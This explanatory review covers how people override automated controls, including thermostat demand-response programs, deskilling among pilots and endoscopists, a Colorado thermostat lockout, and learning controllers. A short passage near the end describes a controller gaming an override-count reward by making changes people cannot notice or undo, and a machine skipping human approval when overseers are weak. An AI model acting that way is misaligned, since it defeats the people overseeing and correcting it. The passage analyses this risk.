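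Someone who disables automatic blinds because they spoil a pleasant morning also loses the blinds' protection against afternoon heat. An override that lasted until the end of the day might have kept some of these people from disabling the system. None of these experiments varied how long an override lasted, though that would be simple to test.

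## Do people lose the habit and skill of overriding?

When a machine takes over a task, many people stop doing it by hand, and some may get worse at it. There is fairly good evidence that people lose the habit, but the evidence that they lose the skill is mixed. Later studies haven't repeated the result of the best-known study of doctors who use AI.

### Willingness, habit and skill

Willingness is being ready to overrule a controller that does something unwelcome. People might lose it if they come to feel that the utility knows best or that objecting is pointless. Habit is doing or checking something without deciding to each time, such as glancing at the thermostat on a hot afternoon. Skill is being able to judge what the controller is doing and to do the job properly in its place.

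Someone who has lost the habit of overriding may only need a reminder, while someone who has lost the skill needs practice. Neither remedy will help someone who no longer wants to step in. A log of overrides doesn't show whether a person has lost the habit, the skill or the desire, since any of these losses would appear as fewer overrides.

### When the people who object have left

Override rates can also fall without anyone losing the habit or skill of overriding, because people who dislike being controlled are more likely to leave. This is a form of survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions from only those who remain.

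Suppose 1,000 homes join a program. Of these, 200 override 40% of events and the other 800 override 5%, so the override rate is 12% of home-events. If half of the frequent overriders leave before the second summer, the rate falls to 8.9%, even if no household changes how often it overrides. If they all leave, it falls to 5%.

Comparing the same homes in both summers avoids this mistake. If half of the frequent overriders left, the 900 remaining homes had an override rate of 8.9% in the first summer too, so their rate didn't fall. The published rates for Ontario and Indiana don't allow this comparison. Past overriders tend to override again, but that doesn't show whether they do it more or less often than before.

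### Nine years of Californian thermostats

Long-term thermostat records give some idea of whether people lose interest in their controls. In *Who Programs Their Thermostat and How?*, Méndez, Meier and colleagues analysed data recorded from 2017 to 2025 by 1,263 ecobee thermostats in California. Nearly all the thermostats had at least three years of data, though few may have been in use for all nine.

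An ecobee thermostat comes with three schedules, called Home, Sleep and Away, and owners can add others. The researchers found that Californians had created schedules with names such as "yoga", "movie time" and "peak cost".

In the largest group, with 801 thermostats (63.4%), households used only the factory schedules, and their temperature settings didn't drift from year to year. The settings didn't detectably change even in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted daily routines. Households in another group of 373 (29.5%) kept adding their own schedules over the years.

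There is little sign here that interested people give up. The share of thermostats with at least one custom schedule rose gradually until 2019 and has stayed between 20% and 25% since. Most of the other households seem never to have made a habit of changing their schedules. Méndez and colleagues think campaigns are unlikely to change this, and they recommend that utilities and manufacturers redesign the factory schedules instead. That might save energy, but it would also give whoever designs the schedules a lot of influence over people who rarely revisit them.

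The record is limited as evidence about engagement. A group average can stay stable even when households change in opposite directions. Households that kept the three factory schedules may also have adjusted them. A group of 40 thermostats used those schedules with unusually economical temperatures, in winter typically about 65°F at home, 60°F asleep and 58°F away. The researchers also favored thermostats with the longest and most complete records, so people who soon replaced theirs or stopped sharing data are probably underrepresented.

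More importantly, Méndez and colleagues left measuring overrides during utility events to future research. Someone who never edits a schedule may still turn the thermostat down whenever the house gets hot, so unchanged settings are as weak a guide to how often people override here as they were in Ontario.

### Offices where sensors switched off the lights

An experiment with office lights gives clearer evidence of a fading habit. For *Behavioral Aspects of Lighting and Occupancy Sensors in Private Offices*, Pigg, Eilers and Reed monitored 63 private offices in a new university building in Milwaukee, Wisconsin, minute by minute for 11 months in 1995.

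Every office had a sensor that detected whether anyone was there. In 18 of them, the sensor switched off the lights about ten minutes after the person left. In another 21, which had the same wall switches, the project team disconnected the sensor from the lights but still used it to record when people came and went. (The remaining offices had lights that adjusted to daylight, and the main comparison left them out.)

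In 20 of the 21 offices without a working sensor, the occupants switched off the lights at least 90% of the time when they left for four hours or more. Over the 11 months, this group left lights on overnight only three times. People with working sensors switched off the lights by hand only about half the time when they left for a long period.

Offices varied widely around that average. In 4 of the 18 offices with working sensors, people almost never switched off the lights themselves before a long absence, while in 7 they still did so more than 90% of the time. The sensors seem to have ended the habit for some people and left it intact for others. In a survey, 17 people described how the new controls had changed the way they used their lights, and 12 of them said they no longer bothered with the switches.

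The sensors also saved less electricity, because the lights stayed on for another ten minutes or so whenever someone relied on the sensor to turn them off. Pigg and colleagues estimate that the sensors would have saved 234 hours of lighting per office each year if nobody had changed their behavior. The sensors actually saved 164 hours, or 30% less.

People may also have become less active in choosing the brightness, which the sensors didn't control. The wall switches let them light some or all of the bulbs. People with working sensors used every bulb 95% of the time, compared with 89% for those without, although this difference could be due to chance. Yet two-thirds of the people who answered a later survey preferred having two switches to having one, so people may still value having a control they seldom use.

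The researchers compared people with and without working sensors, rather than following the same people before and after they got sensors. The group without working sensors had relatively more staff and fewer faculty, and staff and faculty may have had different habits to begin with. But the gap between about 50% and more than 90% is large, and the survey answers support the idea that the sensors caused it.

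People still knew how to use a light switch. One woman had been relying on a sensor that was disconnected, and she asked the project team why her lights didn't go off by themselves. When she learned that the sensor didn't control them, she began switching them off by hand. It isn't clear whether the others would have adjusted as quickly, because the university put working sensors in all the offices in January 1996, so nobody could observe what people did after losing them.

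### Why taking over requires practice

Most automated tasks that people supervise are harder than switching off a light. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that automation takes away the practice people need to take over when it fails. The paper was mainly about industrial plants, where operators who used to run the process by hand mostly watched a computer run it.

When people don't use their physical skills, those skills deteriorate, particularly the sense of how much to adjust something and when. Unused knowledge also becomes harder to recall. When the automation fails, the operator has to take over a process that has probably already gone wrong, which is harder than running it normally. An operator who is out of practice may overcorrect and set the process swinging back and forth, which makes it hard to tell whether the plant is still faulty or the operator has misjudged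 the correction.

The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking charge, to get a feel for the process. An operator taking over in an emergency has no time for that. The automation may even have hidden the fault by compensating for it until it became too large to control.

Bainbridge feared that these problems would grow over time. The first people to supervise an automated plant had once run it by hand, but their successors would never have learned how. Operators also get less practice when a system is more reliable, so she suggested that the most successful automation might need the greatest investment in training.

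People who lose the skill to override automation don't necessarily lose the willingness. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual. Running it manually would have helped the operators stay in practice.

### Airline pilots without their navigation computer

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested some of these ideas on 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots had flown an average of 17,844 hours, 73% of that time in aircraft with a flight management computer, which tracks the plane's position and guides it along a planned route.

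The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand. While approaching the airport area, they strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude in 1 of 48 cases with the autopilot on and in 5 of 48 when flying manually, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. They held altitude about as well without the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer, even though only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both it and the autopilot off.

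The pilots had much more trouble keeping track of the flight. None of them practised navigating without the computer, and when they had to do it in the simulator, only one avoided significant errors. Seven misjudged the missed approach point, where a pilot who isn't in a position to land must climb away. Six then flew the wrong heading.

The researchers also made instruments fail and turned off the warnings that normally alert the crew. All 16 pilots commented on a faulty altimeter, but only 11 checked it against the others in the cockpit, and 12 drifted off their altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 pilots came close to stalling at least once, and half set off the stall warning four or more times. They noticed that something was wrong but had trouble identifying the problem or correcting it in time. Operators of any automated system can fail in the same way, and a clearer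 alarm won't help much if they have trouble understanding the fault.

Pilots whose thoughts strayed from the flight more often also made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, so mind-wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation in errors. Casner and colleagues think pilots keep these skills better if they follow closely what the computer is doing. That is plausible, but some pilots may be less attentive whether or not they use automation, and a sample of 16 is too small to separate these explanations.

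These pilots hadn't taken the same tests earlier in their careers, so the study doesn't show how much skill they had lost. Casner and colleagues cite a 1971 experiment that tested pilots after training and again after four months without flying. The pilots' physical control of the aircraft held up surprisingly well, but they had become significantly worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of where they were. Those pilots had stopped flying altogether, though, whereas airline pilots can still follow the automation as it works.

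### Colonoscopies after doctors began using AI

A more recent test involves AI in colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark suspicious growths on the screen. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced such software in late 2021. From then on, the AI was on some days and off others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before it arrived and the three months after. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods. They had an average of 27.6 years of experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

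The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The drop was six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

Other changes at the centers could explain at least part of this drop. Poland suspended its national screening program in January 2022, which freed the centers to see more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests the doctors may have been more tired or had less time for each patient. The additional patients may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for.

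Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, also below the earlier 28.4%. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could have lowered both rates. So could lost skill, if the AI made up for only about half of the loss. Budzyń and colleagues also found almost no change in the number of advanced adenomas per examination, from 0.062 to 0.063. Doctors may therefore have missed mainly less serious growths, though advanced ones were too rare to confirm this.

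If the AI did cause the decline, it may have affected habit more than skill. Osmani doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggests their habits may have changed. Budzyń and colleagues think that people who rely on AI may become less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors detected less on mammograms when they expected AI support. Since expecting help can't remove a skill, those doctors may have looked less carefully.

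Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, propose a more favorable explanation, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who trust the AI to spot growths may put more effort into other tasks, such as getting the whole lining of the bowel on camera. They consider this dangerous only if nobody preserves the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study raised hypotheses that needed proper trials.

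### Follow-up studies in Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) reports a larger study from Norway. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to confirm that the growth is an adenoma.

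| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before having it. The result for experienced doctors is still compatible with a modest loss, since the lower end of the confidence interval corresponds to a detection rate of about 23% after losing the AI, five percentage points below where they started. The AI hadn't helped these doctors find more polyps, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose much skill.

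Learning could have hidden a loss of skill in the less experienced doctors. On average, they did their last phase about a year and a half after their first, and they would probably have improved in that time anyway. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

The two studies can both be right, because they tested different situations. The Polish doctors were working without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may disappear once doctors stop using the AI. A lapse in attention would fit that pattern better than a lasting loss of skill.

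A three-year study at a single center in Japan, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, also found no decline. The study covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). In examinations without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates continued to improve, and those who had started with low ones showed no significant change. Three years is long enough for doctors to improve with experience, as Pedersen and colleagues point out, so that improvement could have hidden a small harmful effect of AI.

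The Polish result therefore remains unusual. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in that study. The later studies make a large, lasting loss of skill less likely, but they don't rule out that doctors who still use AI on some days look less carefully on days without it.

### Where the losses matter

Overriding a thermostat takes almost no skill. People only have to know whether they are too warm, and they are the best judges of that. They may forget where the control is or that the program allows overrides, but the utility can remind them with one notification. Losing the habit of checking the thermostat isn't very serious either, since people will usually notice when a room is uncomfortable. Willingness to override matters most, because people who believe they shouldn't interfere may put up with a hot house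 even when someone in it is ill.

Habit and skill matter much more in a colonoscopy. A doctor who misses an adenoma isn't warned by discomfort, as a person in a hot room is, and the patient may not learn of the mistake for years. A gradual decline could go unnoticed unless the hospital measures performance with and without AI separately, as van de Sande and colleagues recommend.

Willingness to override can fade in skilled work too. Allan Tucker, another expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, points out that a doctor who overrules an AI system and turns out to be wrong will have to defend that decision. Agreeing with the AI may feel safer, so a doctor with the skill to spot its mistake could still let it stand.

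There is less evidence about people who learn a job with automation from the start, the group that most worried Bainbridge. Even the less experienced Norwegian doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began, and all 16 airline pilots said they had trained extensively in flying by hand. Studies of people like these may underestimate the problem for a generation that has always had AI.

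### Does practice prevent the loss?

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time each shift, or having them practice in a simulator if that was impossible. A simulator can only reproduce faults that somebody has thought of, so she also recommended teaching general strategies for solving unfamiliar problems.

People need this kind of practice outside automation too. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on retaining skills, notes that soldiers have to stay prepared for some tasks that they may never perform for real. In one study cited by Casner and colleagues, people retained complex procedural skills for at least a year after a single session in a realistic simulator. That is encouraging for rare emergencies, but it doesn't show that an occasional session can make up for relying on automation every day.

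The pilots' results were less encouraging. Seven of the 16 said that their airline's regular training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the simulated failures no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures, which wouldn't prepare pilots for new ones. The comparison was very small and relied on the pilots' memories of their training, so it is weak evidence against practice in general. It does suggest that drills people have learned to expect may be of limited use.

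For colonoscopy, van de Sande and colleagues propose regular periods of work or simulation with the AI off, but they haven't tested this. The Polish doctors were already doing something similar, as they did 47% of their examinations without the AI after it was introduced. If the AI did cause their detection rate to fall, that much work without it wasn't enough to prevent the fall. Practice might work better if doctors also found out what they had missed, for example by having the AI check a recording afterwards. Bainbridge held that operators develop their knowledge of a process only by using that knowledge and seeing how well it works, and doctors doing an ordinary colonoscopy without AI don't find out about growths that nobody saw.

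## Why do operators limit override, and what protects it?

Utilities limit override because a small share of households can cancel much of the power reduction the utility was counting on, especially late in an event. Most utilities respond with payments, prices or shorter events, but some contracts also let the utility block overrides in an emergency. Building and product rules in California and Britain protect people's ability to override, but in many other programs the only protection is the utility's promise.

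### How 15% of households can cost half the savings

Southern California Edison's 2019 thermostat program lost half its cooling savings to overrides, although only about 15% of participants overrode each event. This estimate comes from *Quantifying the Impact of Participant Override Behavior on a Summer Demand Response* (2022), which combined override records from the 403 thermostats mentioned earlier with a model of how much power their air conditioners used.

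When a household overrides, it stops saving power and for a while uses more than it would have on an ordinary afternoon, because its air conditioner has to cool a house that has been warming for an hour or two. Suppose 100 air conditioners each draw 3 kilowatts when running and normally run half the time, for an average of 1.5 kilowatts each. They hardly run in the first hour of an event, but by the third hour most have started again.

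| Invented example, 100 homes | First hour | Third hour |
|---|---|---|
| Saving in each home that hasn't overridden | 1.2 kW | 0.3 kW |
| Homes cooling back down after an override | 5 | 15 |
| Extra power each of those homes uses | 1.5 kW | 1.5 kW |
| Total saving if nobody overrides | 120 kW | 30 kW |
| Total saving with the overrides | 106.5 kW | 3 kW |

Overrides reduced the utility's savings by 11% in the first hour and 90% in the third. If 17 homes had been cooling back down in the third hour instead of 15, the group would have used slightly more power than with no event.

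The Edison results followed this pattern. *Quantifying the Impact of Override Behavior on a Summer Demand Response Program* found that overrides did the least damage in the first hour, and that after 160 minutes they pushed the group's electricity use above what it would have been with no program at all. Homes also use extra power to cool down after an ordinary event, when the utility can usually supply it. An override moves that extra use into the hours when power is short.

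### What the program was worth to the grid

Effective load carrying capability is one measure of how far planners can rely on a program when power is scarce. Planners first simulate the power system without the program and calculate the risk of a shortage. They then add the program and increase demand until the risk returns to its original level. If a program rated at 100 megawatts lets the system serve 34 megawatts of extra demand at the same risk, its effective load carrying capability is 34%.

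Overrides lowered the Edison program's figure from 34% to 25%, so the utility would have to find another 9 megawatts elsewhere for every 100 megawatts of rated capacity. The program lost about a quarter of its value to reliability, compared with half of its cooling savings. One possible reason is that the measure gives most weight to the hours when a shortage is likely, and overrides may have had less effect in those hours.

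The loss depends heavily on how long events last. Wildstein, Craig and Vaishnav (2023), in *Participant Overrides Can Halve the Reliability Value of Direct Load Control Programs*, used the same kind of override data to model alternative programs for California. Overrides made little difference to a program with one-hour events but could remove 60% of the reliability value of a program with three- or four-hour events. In Edison's own events, people overrode in similar ways whatever the length. Longer events therefore seem to have lost more because, later in an event, the homes still taking part were saving less while those that had overridden were using extra power.

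*A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response events* reported a loss of the same order of magnitude as its 12.9% override rate, which sounds much smaller than half but could mean 20% or 30%. The two studies may also have calculated the loss differently. The Edison figures include both the savings a home gives up and the extra power it uses to cool down, but the published summary of the larger study doesn't make clear whether its figure includes that extra power. Leaving it out would make the loss smaller. The larger study is a better guide to typical programs, and the Edison study shows how bad the loss can get in long events.

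### Staggered events in Sacramento

In the Sacramento program, a loss of savings in the last hour can lower the credit the utility gets for all four hours. The utility wants its thermostats to count as resource adequacy, the capacity it must show it can call on when demand is high. To qualify, a resource has to respond for four hours, and it gets credit only for its weakest hour. In four ordinary four-hour events in 2024, Liddell and colleagues found that the average saving per home fell from 1.32 kilowatts in the best hour to 0.34 in the worst. For 10,000 homes, the utility could count only 3.4 megawatts, even though the average over the whole event was 7 megawatts.

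The evaluation doesn't separate overrides from air conditioners that restarted on their own, so it can't show how much of the decline people caused.

To even out the savings, the utility staggered the start times across homes in some events, so that some homes reached their hour of greatest savings as savings in others declined.

| Average saving per home | Best hour | Worst hour | Whole event |
|---|---|---|---|
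| 2024, four hours, all homes start together | 1.32 kW | 0.34 kW | 0.70 kW |
| 2024, four hours, staggered | 0.66 kW | 0.48 kW | 0.54 kW |
| 2024, three hours, all homes start together | 1.26 kW | 0.48 kW | 0.82 kW |
| 2024, three hours, staggered | 0.85 kW | 0.61 kW | 0.72 kW |

Staggering raised the reduction in the worst hour of the four-hour events by about 40%, but it lowered the average reduction by nearly a quarter. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the utility gets credit for reductions. Liddell and colleagues point out that the need for a flat reduction comes from accounting rules and planning software, not from the grid itself.

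In August 2025, the utility tried grouping homes by their past behavior. If a home had saved power for the first two hours of an earlier event but not the third, the utility put it in a two-hour group. The staggered homes did no better in their worst hour that day than the homes controlled as usual (0.50 kilowatts in both groups), although the two groups may not have been comparable. The idea is still attractive because homes whose occupants tend to override after two hours get a two-hour event, and everyone keeps the ability to override. The utility also doesn't need to know whether the occupants got too hot or the house warmed up quickly.

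### Making people pay for an override

Some Sacramento households also pay an extra 50 cents per kilowatt-hour during events, in exchange for paying 2 cents less during most other summer hours. If a family overrides and its 3-kilowatt air conditioner runs for a full hour, the family pays an extra $1.50. It can still override, but it has a reason to consider whether the cooler room is worth the money.

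From 2023 to 2025, these households saved an average of 0.98 kilowatts each during events, compared with 0.74 for the other participants. In the fourth hour, they saved about twice as much as the others. That could mean they overrode less, but they may also have had better-insulated homes or turned off other appliances.

The price may not have caused the difference. The utility had mostly recruited customers whose past electricity use meant they would probably save money under the new prices without changing anything, and others had asked to join. The group was also small, with only about 600 customers. Liddell and colleagues recommend assigning the price at random to show whether it works. The new pricing was also more complicated for customers and cost the utility more, mainly because of the discount in other hours.

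*A Hierarchical Approach to Multi-Energy Demand Response* (2020) reports that New York's ConEd paid $2.50 per hour for each air conditioner during events, or $5 per hour to people who took part in every event. Over ten three-hour events, someone with one air conditioner who never missed an event would earn $150. If one override counted as missing an event, that person would earn $2.50 for each of the other 27 hours, or $67.50. The first override would cost them $82.50, but each later one would cost only $7.50. A bonus like this strongly discourages the first override but does little to discourage later ones. Someone who overrides once because of illness also loses as much as someone who does so for a trivial reason.

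Regulators can also push utilities toward limiting opt-outs. In 2019, South Dakota's utility commission asked the electricity company Xcel Energy why customers should get a rebate for a thermostat program if they could opt out of its events. Xcel answered in *Data Request No. 1-22* (2019) that it would track opt-outs and could change the terms for customers who abused the option, or remove them from the program. Its Minnesota terms, attached as an example, let customers opt out of "most Events". Xcel had historically called no more than ten of these voluntary events in a season.

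### The Colorado lockout

Xcel used the exception on August 30, 2022. Temperatures around Denver were in the 90s, and a power plant unit in Pueblo had unexpectedly gone offline. The company locked the thermostats of about 22,000 Colorado customers for several hours, the first time it had done so in the program's six years.

Tony Talarico tried to turn up the air conditioning on one of those thermostats at a house in Arvada. According to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*, he saw a message that the temperature was locked because of an energy emergency. He had always been able to override such messages, but this time the thermostat stayed at "78 or 79". Dozens of other customers complained on social media, and some reported that their homes had reached 88°F.

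A lock at 79°F doesn't explain a temperature of 88°F, because the air conditioner should start again once the house gets warmer than the locked setting. Those homes may have had air conditioners that couldn't keep up with the heat, or a different kind of control. If so, the lock may not have made them so hot, but the people inside couldn't change the setting to find out.

Customers had received $100 for joining and $25 a year afterwards. 9NEWS's *Xcel took over thermostats of thousands of customers for the first time* reports that Xcel's website warned customers they might be unable to override in rare system emergencies. Emmett Romine, an Xcel vice president, responded to the complaints by saying that the program was voluntary and that a short period of discomfort helped everyone. Talarico said he had no idea a lockout was possible.

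Other customers were confused about what they had joined. Lisa Bledsoe told Denver7 in a follow-up that her house in Greeley had reached 80°F that afternoon. She thought her air conditioner was broken and paid $99 for a technician, who found nothing wrong. Xcel told her that she wasn't in the thermostat program, but she had signed up about ten years earlier for an older one that uses radio switches. Thomas Nunley said he had never joined the thermostat program or received any payment, yet found his thermostat locked without notice.

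Romine agreed that the company should look for ways to communicate better, and warned that more events were possible if the heat continued. Xcel already knew that communication needed work. Its subsidiary Public Service Company of Colorado had announced in April, in its *Summary of 60-Day Notice* (2022), that it would improve how it told customers about enrolment and events, following an evaluation of the program the year before.

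An enrolment page for the program now says customers can "opt out of any event, any time", which is broader than the "most Events" in the Minnesota terms. Xcel Energy may have given up lockouts, but the page only advertises the program, and the contract could still make an exception for emergencies.

It isn't clear how many people left because of the lockout. Xcel Energy's *2022 Third Quarter Colorado DSM Roundtable Update* (2022) reports more than 6,300 new participants in the first nine months of that year, but most of that period came before the lockout, and the update doesn't give the number who left. KLIF's August 2026 report of a Colorado woman held at 79°F may rest on old footage of the 2022 event, so it isn't reliable evidence of a second lockout.

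### Was it justified?

The best argument for the lockout is that a blackout would have been worse. If demand exceeds supply, equipment can be damaged and the power can stay off for a long time. *Electricity Demand Response* (O'Connor, 2026), a briefing for Colorado's legislature, explains that utilities may prevent this with rolling blackouts, which cut off one area after another. A rolling blackout switches off everybody's air conditioning, including for people who never agreed to any control. Compared with that, a few hours at 79°F seems mild for people who had accepted payment.

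Appeals to save power voluntarily are less dependable. *Residential electricity demand on CAISO Flex Alert days* examined about 200,000 Southern Californian homes on 17 days between 2015 and 2020 when the grid operator asked the public to cut back. The response ranged from an 18% drop in electricity use to a 3% increase. In August 2025, Xcel Energy (2025) asked Coloradans to set their thermostats to 78°F or higher from 3 to 10 p.m., roughly the temperature it had enforced three years earlier. An ordinary thermostat event that people can override is more dependable than an appeal because it cuts electricity use in every home where people do nothing.

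Nobody has published how much a lockout in Colorado adds to the savings from an ordinary event, but a rough estimate is possible. If each of the 22,190 participants saved 0.7 kilowatts, the average in Sacramento's four-hour events, the total would be about 16 megawatts. Suppose that average already reflects overrides. If overrides had halved the savings, as in the Edison program, blocking them would add another 16 megawatts. If they had removed only 13% of the savings, blocking them would add a little over 2 megawatts. A large power plant unit can supply several hundred. A few megawatts could still matter when a grid is at its limit, but the case for a lockout depends on the grid being that close to its limit, and the news reports don't show that Colorado's was.

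The argument from consent also has weaknesses. Talarico was in his partner's home, so the person living with the locked thermostat wasn't necessarily the one who had signed the agreement. Bledsoe had consented to her own program about ten years earlier. And after six summers of events they could always override, participants had come to expect an override, whatever the terms allowed. A yearly reminder, or a separate payment for people willing to accept lockouts, would make it more reasonable to say they had agreed.

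Health is a more serious objection, because heat that is unpleasant for most people can be dangerous for someone old or ill. The utility can't know who is at home or how they are feeling, but the people in the house can, and an override lets them act on it. A blackout would endanger the same people even more, so this objection doesn't rule out every lockout, but it supports an exception that someone can use on the spot. For example, people could override the lockout by confirming that they need cooling urgently, or by paying a high price for the rest of the event. Some people would abuse the exception, but the utility could still keep most of the savings.

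A lockout can also hide the harm it does. If the thermostat doesn't record failed attempts to change the temperature, the utility's log will show an override rate of zero on the day people most wanted to override. People locked out once may also unenroll, and the utility would then lose the savings they would have provided in every later event.

### Programs that promise an override

Several utilities promise not to block overrides. Seattle City Light's *TempWise Pilot Program FAQ* tells customers that the utility will move their thermostats by only 1°F to 3°F and will never reverse a decision to opt out of an event.

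Austin Energy, the city utility in Austin, Texas, went further in a pilot in rental apartments by also removing the financial penalty for overrides. *Splitting The Split Incentive*, by Hernandez, Teng and colleagues, reports that tenants received $50 after their first summer and $25 a year after that. They could override any event and lost the money only if they left the program. Events usually lasted two hours and raised the setpoint by 2°F to 4°F, never above 85°F.

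Only 71 of the 927 thermostats (7.7%) and none of the 2,001 water heater controllers were opted out. But the utility had enrolled tenants by default, with their landlords' agreement, which raised enrolment from an average of 2% to 90% per property. Tenants were told about the program, but many may never have made a decision about it. The 71 opt-outs also don't show how often people overrode individual events. Austin protected override well but relied on weak consent to enrolment. Colorado was almost the reverse, since customers there had signed up but lost the override.

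The pilot's savings were small. In 2024, thermostat events reduced demand by an average of 2.2 kilowatts per property, or 3.2%, across roughly 200 apartments. It is unclear whether allowing overrides without penalties limited the savings, because the results are preliminary and the pilot also had trouble with network dead zones and complicated thermostats. But the pilot provides no evidence that a program without penalties can deliver large savings.

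### Rules that guarantee an override

A legal standard for the device itself is harder to change than a utility's promise, which the utility can change when it rewrites its terms. California adopted a standard that protects override after first proposing one that would have limited it. In its draft building standards for 2008, the California Energy Commission proposed requiring new homes to have thermostats that could receive a utility's signals by radio. People could have overridden signals about high prices, but not those sent in an emergency. The commission withdrew the proposal in January 2008 after a public outcry.

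California's building standards now require an "occupant controlled smart thermostat" to let occupants change its settings at any time, including during a demand response event (Joint Appendix JA5). The rule makes no exception for grid emergencies, when the 2008 draft would have blocked override. It applies to thermostats that have to meet the building standards, not to every thermostat sold in shops.

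Great Britain has a similar rule for new car chargers sold for homes and workplaces, the Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021. These chargers come with a default schedule that avoids the hours of highest demand, and they can take part in demand response, but people must be able to override both. A driver who needs the car urgently can therefore charge it at 6 p.m. The regulations also require chargers to refuse an operation that could endanger someone's health or safety, so the limit on override concerns physical danger rather than a shortage of power.

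These rules require the control to take effect when someone uses it, but they don't make sure that people notice an event or know they can stop it. The EU's AI Act has a comparable requirement for high-risk AI systems, and it also leaves some of that work to the people running the system. Device rules also don't control what a utility pays. A thermostat that met California's standard would have let Talarico lower the temperature in Arvada, but the utility could still have stopped the yearly payment or removed the household from the program afterwards.

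## What happens when a controller learns from overrides?

A controller that learns from overrides can get better at keeping people comfortable, and in simulations overrides have become rarer as controllers learned. But if designers reward a controller for few overrides, it can score just as well by making changes that people don't notice or can't easily undo. The building studies report no deployed controller that has learned to do this. Theoretical work in AI safety on a more general form of the problem suggests that a machine has less reason to wait for people's approval when those people are bad at catching its mistakes.

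### How researchers predict an override

A controller that learns by trial and error makes many mistakes, so researchers often train it on simulated people first. The simulated people need a rule for when to override. In *CityLearn v2*, the rule first sets the probability that someone will override in the next hour, given the indoor temperature, and then determines how far that person moves the setpoint.

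Kaspar and colleagues fitted a rule of this kind to winter records from ecobee thermostats in Quebec. The probability that someone turns up the heat in the next hour is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + bT)))

where T is the indoor temperature in degrees Celsius, and a and b are numbers that make the curve match the records. For turning up the heat, b is negative, so the probability rises as the room cools. The values of a and b differ by time of day and between two kinds of household. "Average" households turned up the heat when the room was at 21.0°C on average, while "Tolerant" ones waited until it was at 19.2°C. The published values give these probabilities:

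| Chance of turning up the heat in the next hour | Morning or evening | Night | Middle of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average household, room at 21°C | 2% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Average household, room at 19°C | 15% | 3% | 4% |
| Tolerant household, room at 19°C | 3% | 0.2% | 1.5% |

Another model then predicts whether the change will be smaller or larger than 0.5°C, and it is right about 80% of the time.

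These simulated people are simpler than real ones. Kaspar and colleagues had records from 701 homes but, to isolate discomfort, used only the 119 where people showed some tendency to turn up the heat when the room was colder. They therefore left out many households that probably override out of habit. They also assumed that people were at home 70% of the time, because the thermostats didn't reliably record absences. As a result, treating every override as a complaint about the temperature will work better in this simulation than in a real home.

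### Ten simulated houses in Montreal

Kaspar, Nweye and colleagues used these simulated people to test learning controllers in CityLearn (*Effects of occupant thermostat preferences and override behavior on residential demand response*, 2024). The thermostat and weather records were real, but the ten houses, their heat pumps and all the overrides were simulated.

Each house had its own controller, which used reinforcement learning. In this method, software tries different actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually shifts toward actions that bring higher rewards. Every hour, the controller chose how hard to run the heat pump. It received the best possible reward, zero, if the room was between the setpoint and 2°C below it, and a penalty otherwise.

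The controllers trained on the winters of 2020 and 2021 and were tested on January to March 2022. On 25 cold mornings and evenings, a simulated utility lowered the setpoint by 1.1°C for three or four hours. If someone overrode the setpoint, the new setting lasted four hours.

During these events, the houses used 17% less electricity than they would have without the controllers. When the researchers made overrides impossible, the reduction was 22%. A utility that assumed nobody would override would have overestimated the reduction.

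The simulated people overrode 692 times during the test winter, and 143 of those overrides (21%) came during events. Events took up only about 4% of the time, so people overrode five or six times as often per hour during events as at other times. (IBPSA-USA's *Effects of occupant thermostat override behavior on residential demand response*, an announcement of a talk about the study, gives 21% as the share of events that people overrode. The published counts show that it is the share of overrides that came during events.)

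Overrides became rarer and smaller over ten rounds of training, even though the reward didn't include them. This is probably because an untrained controller heats the house badly, so people keep correcting it. As it learns to stay near the setpoint, they have less to correct.

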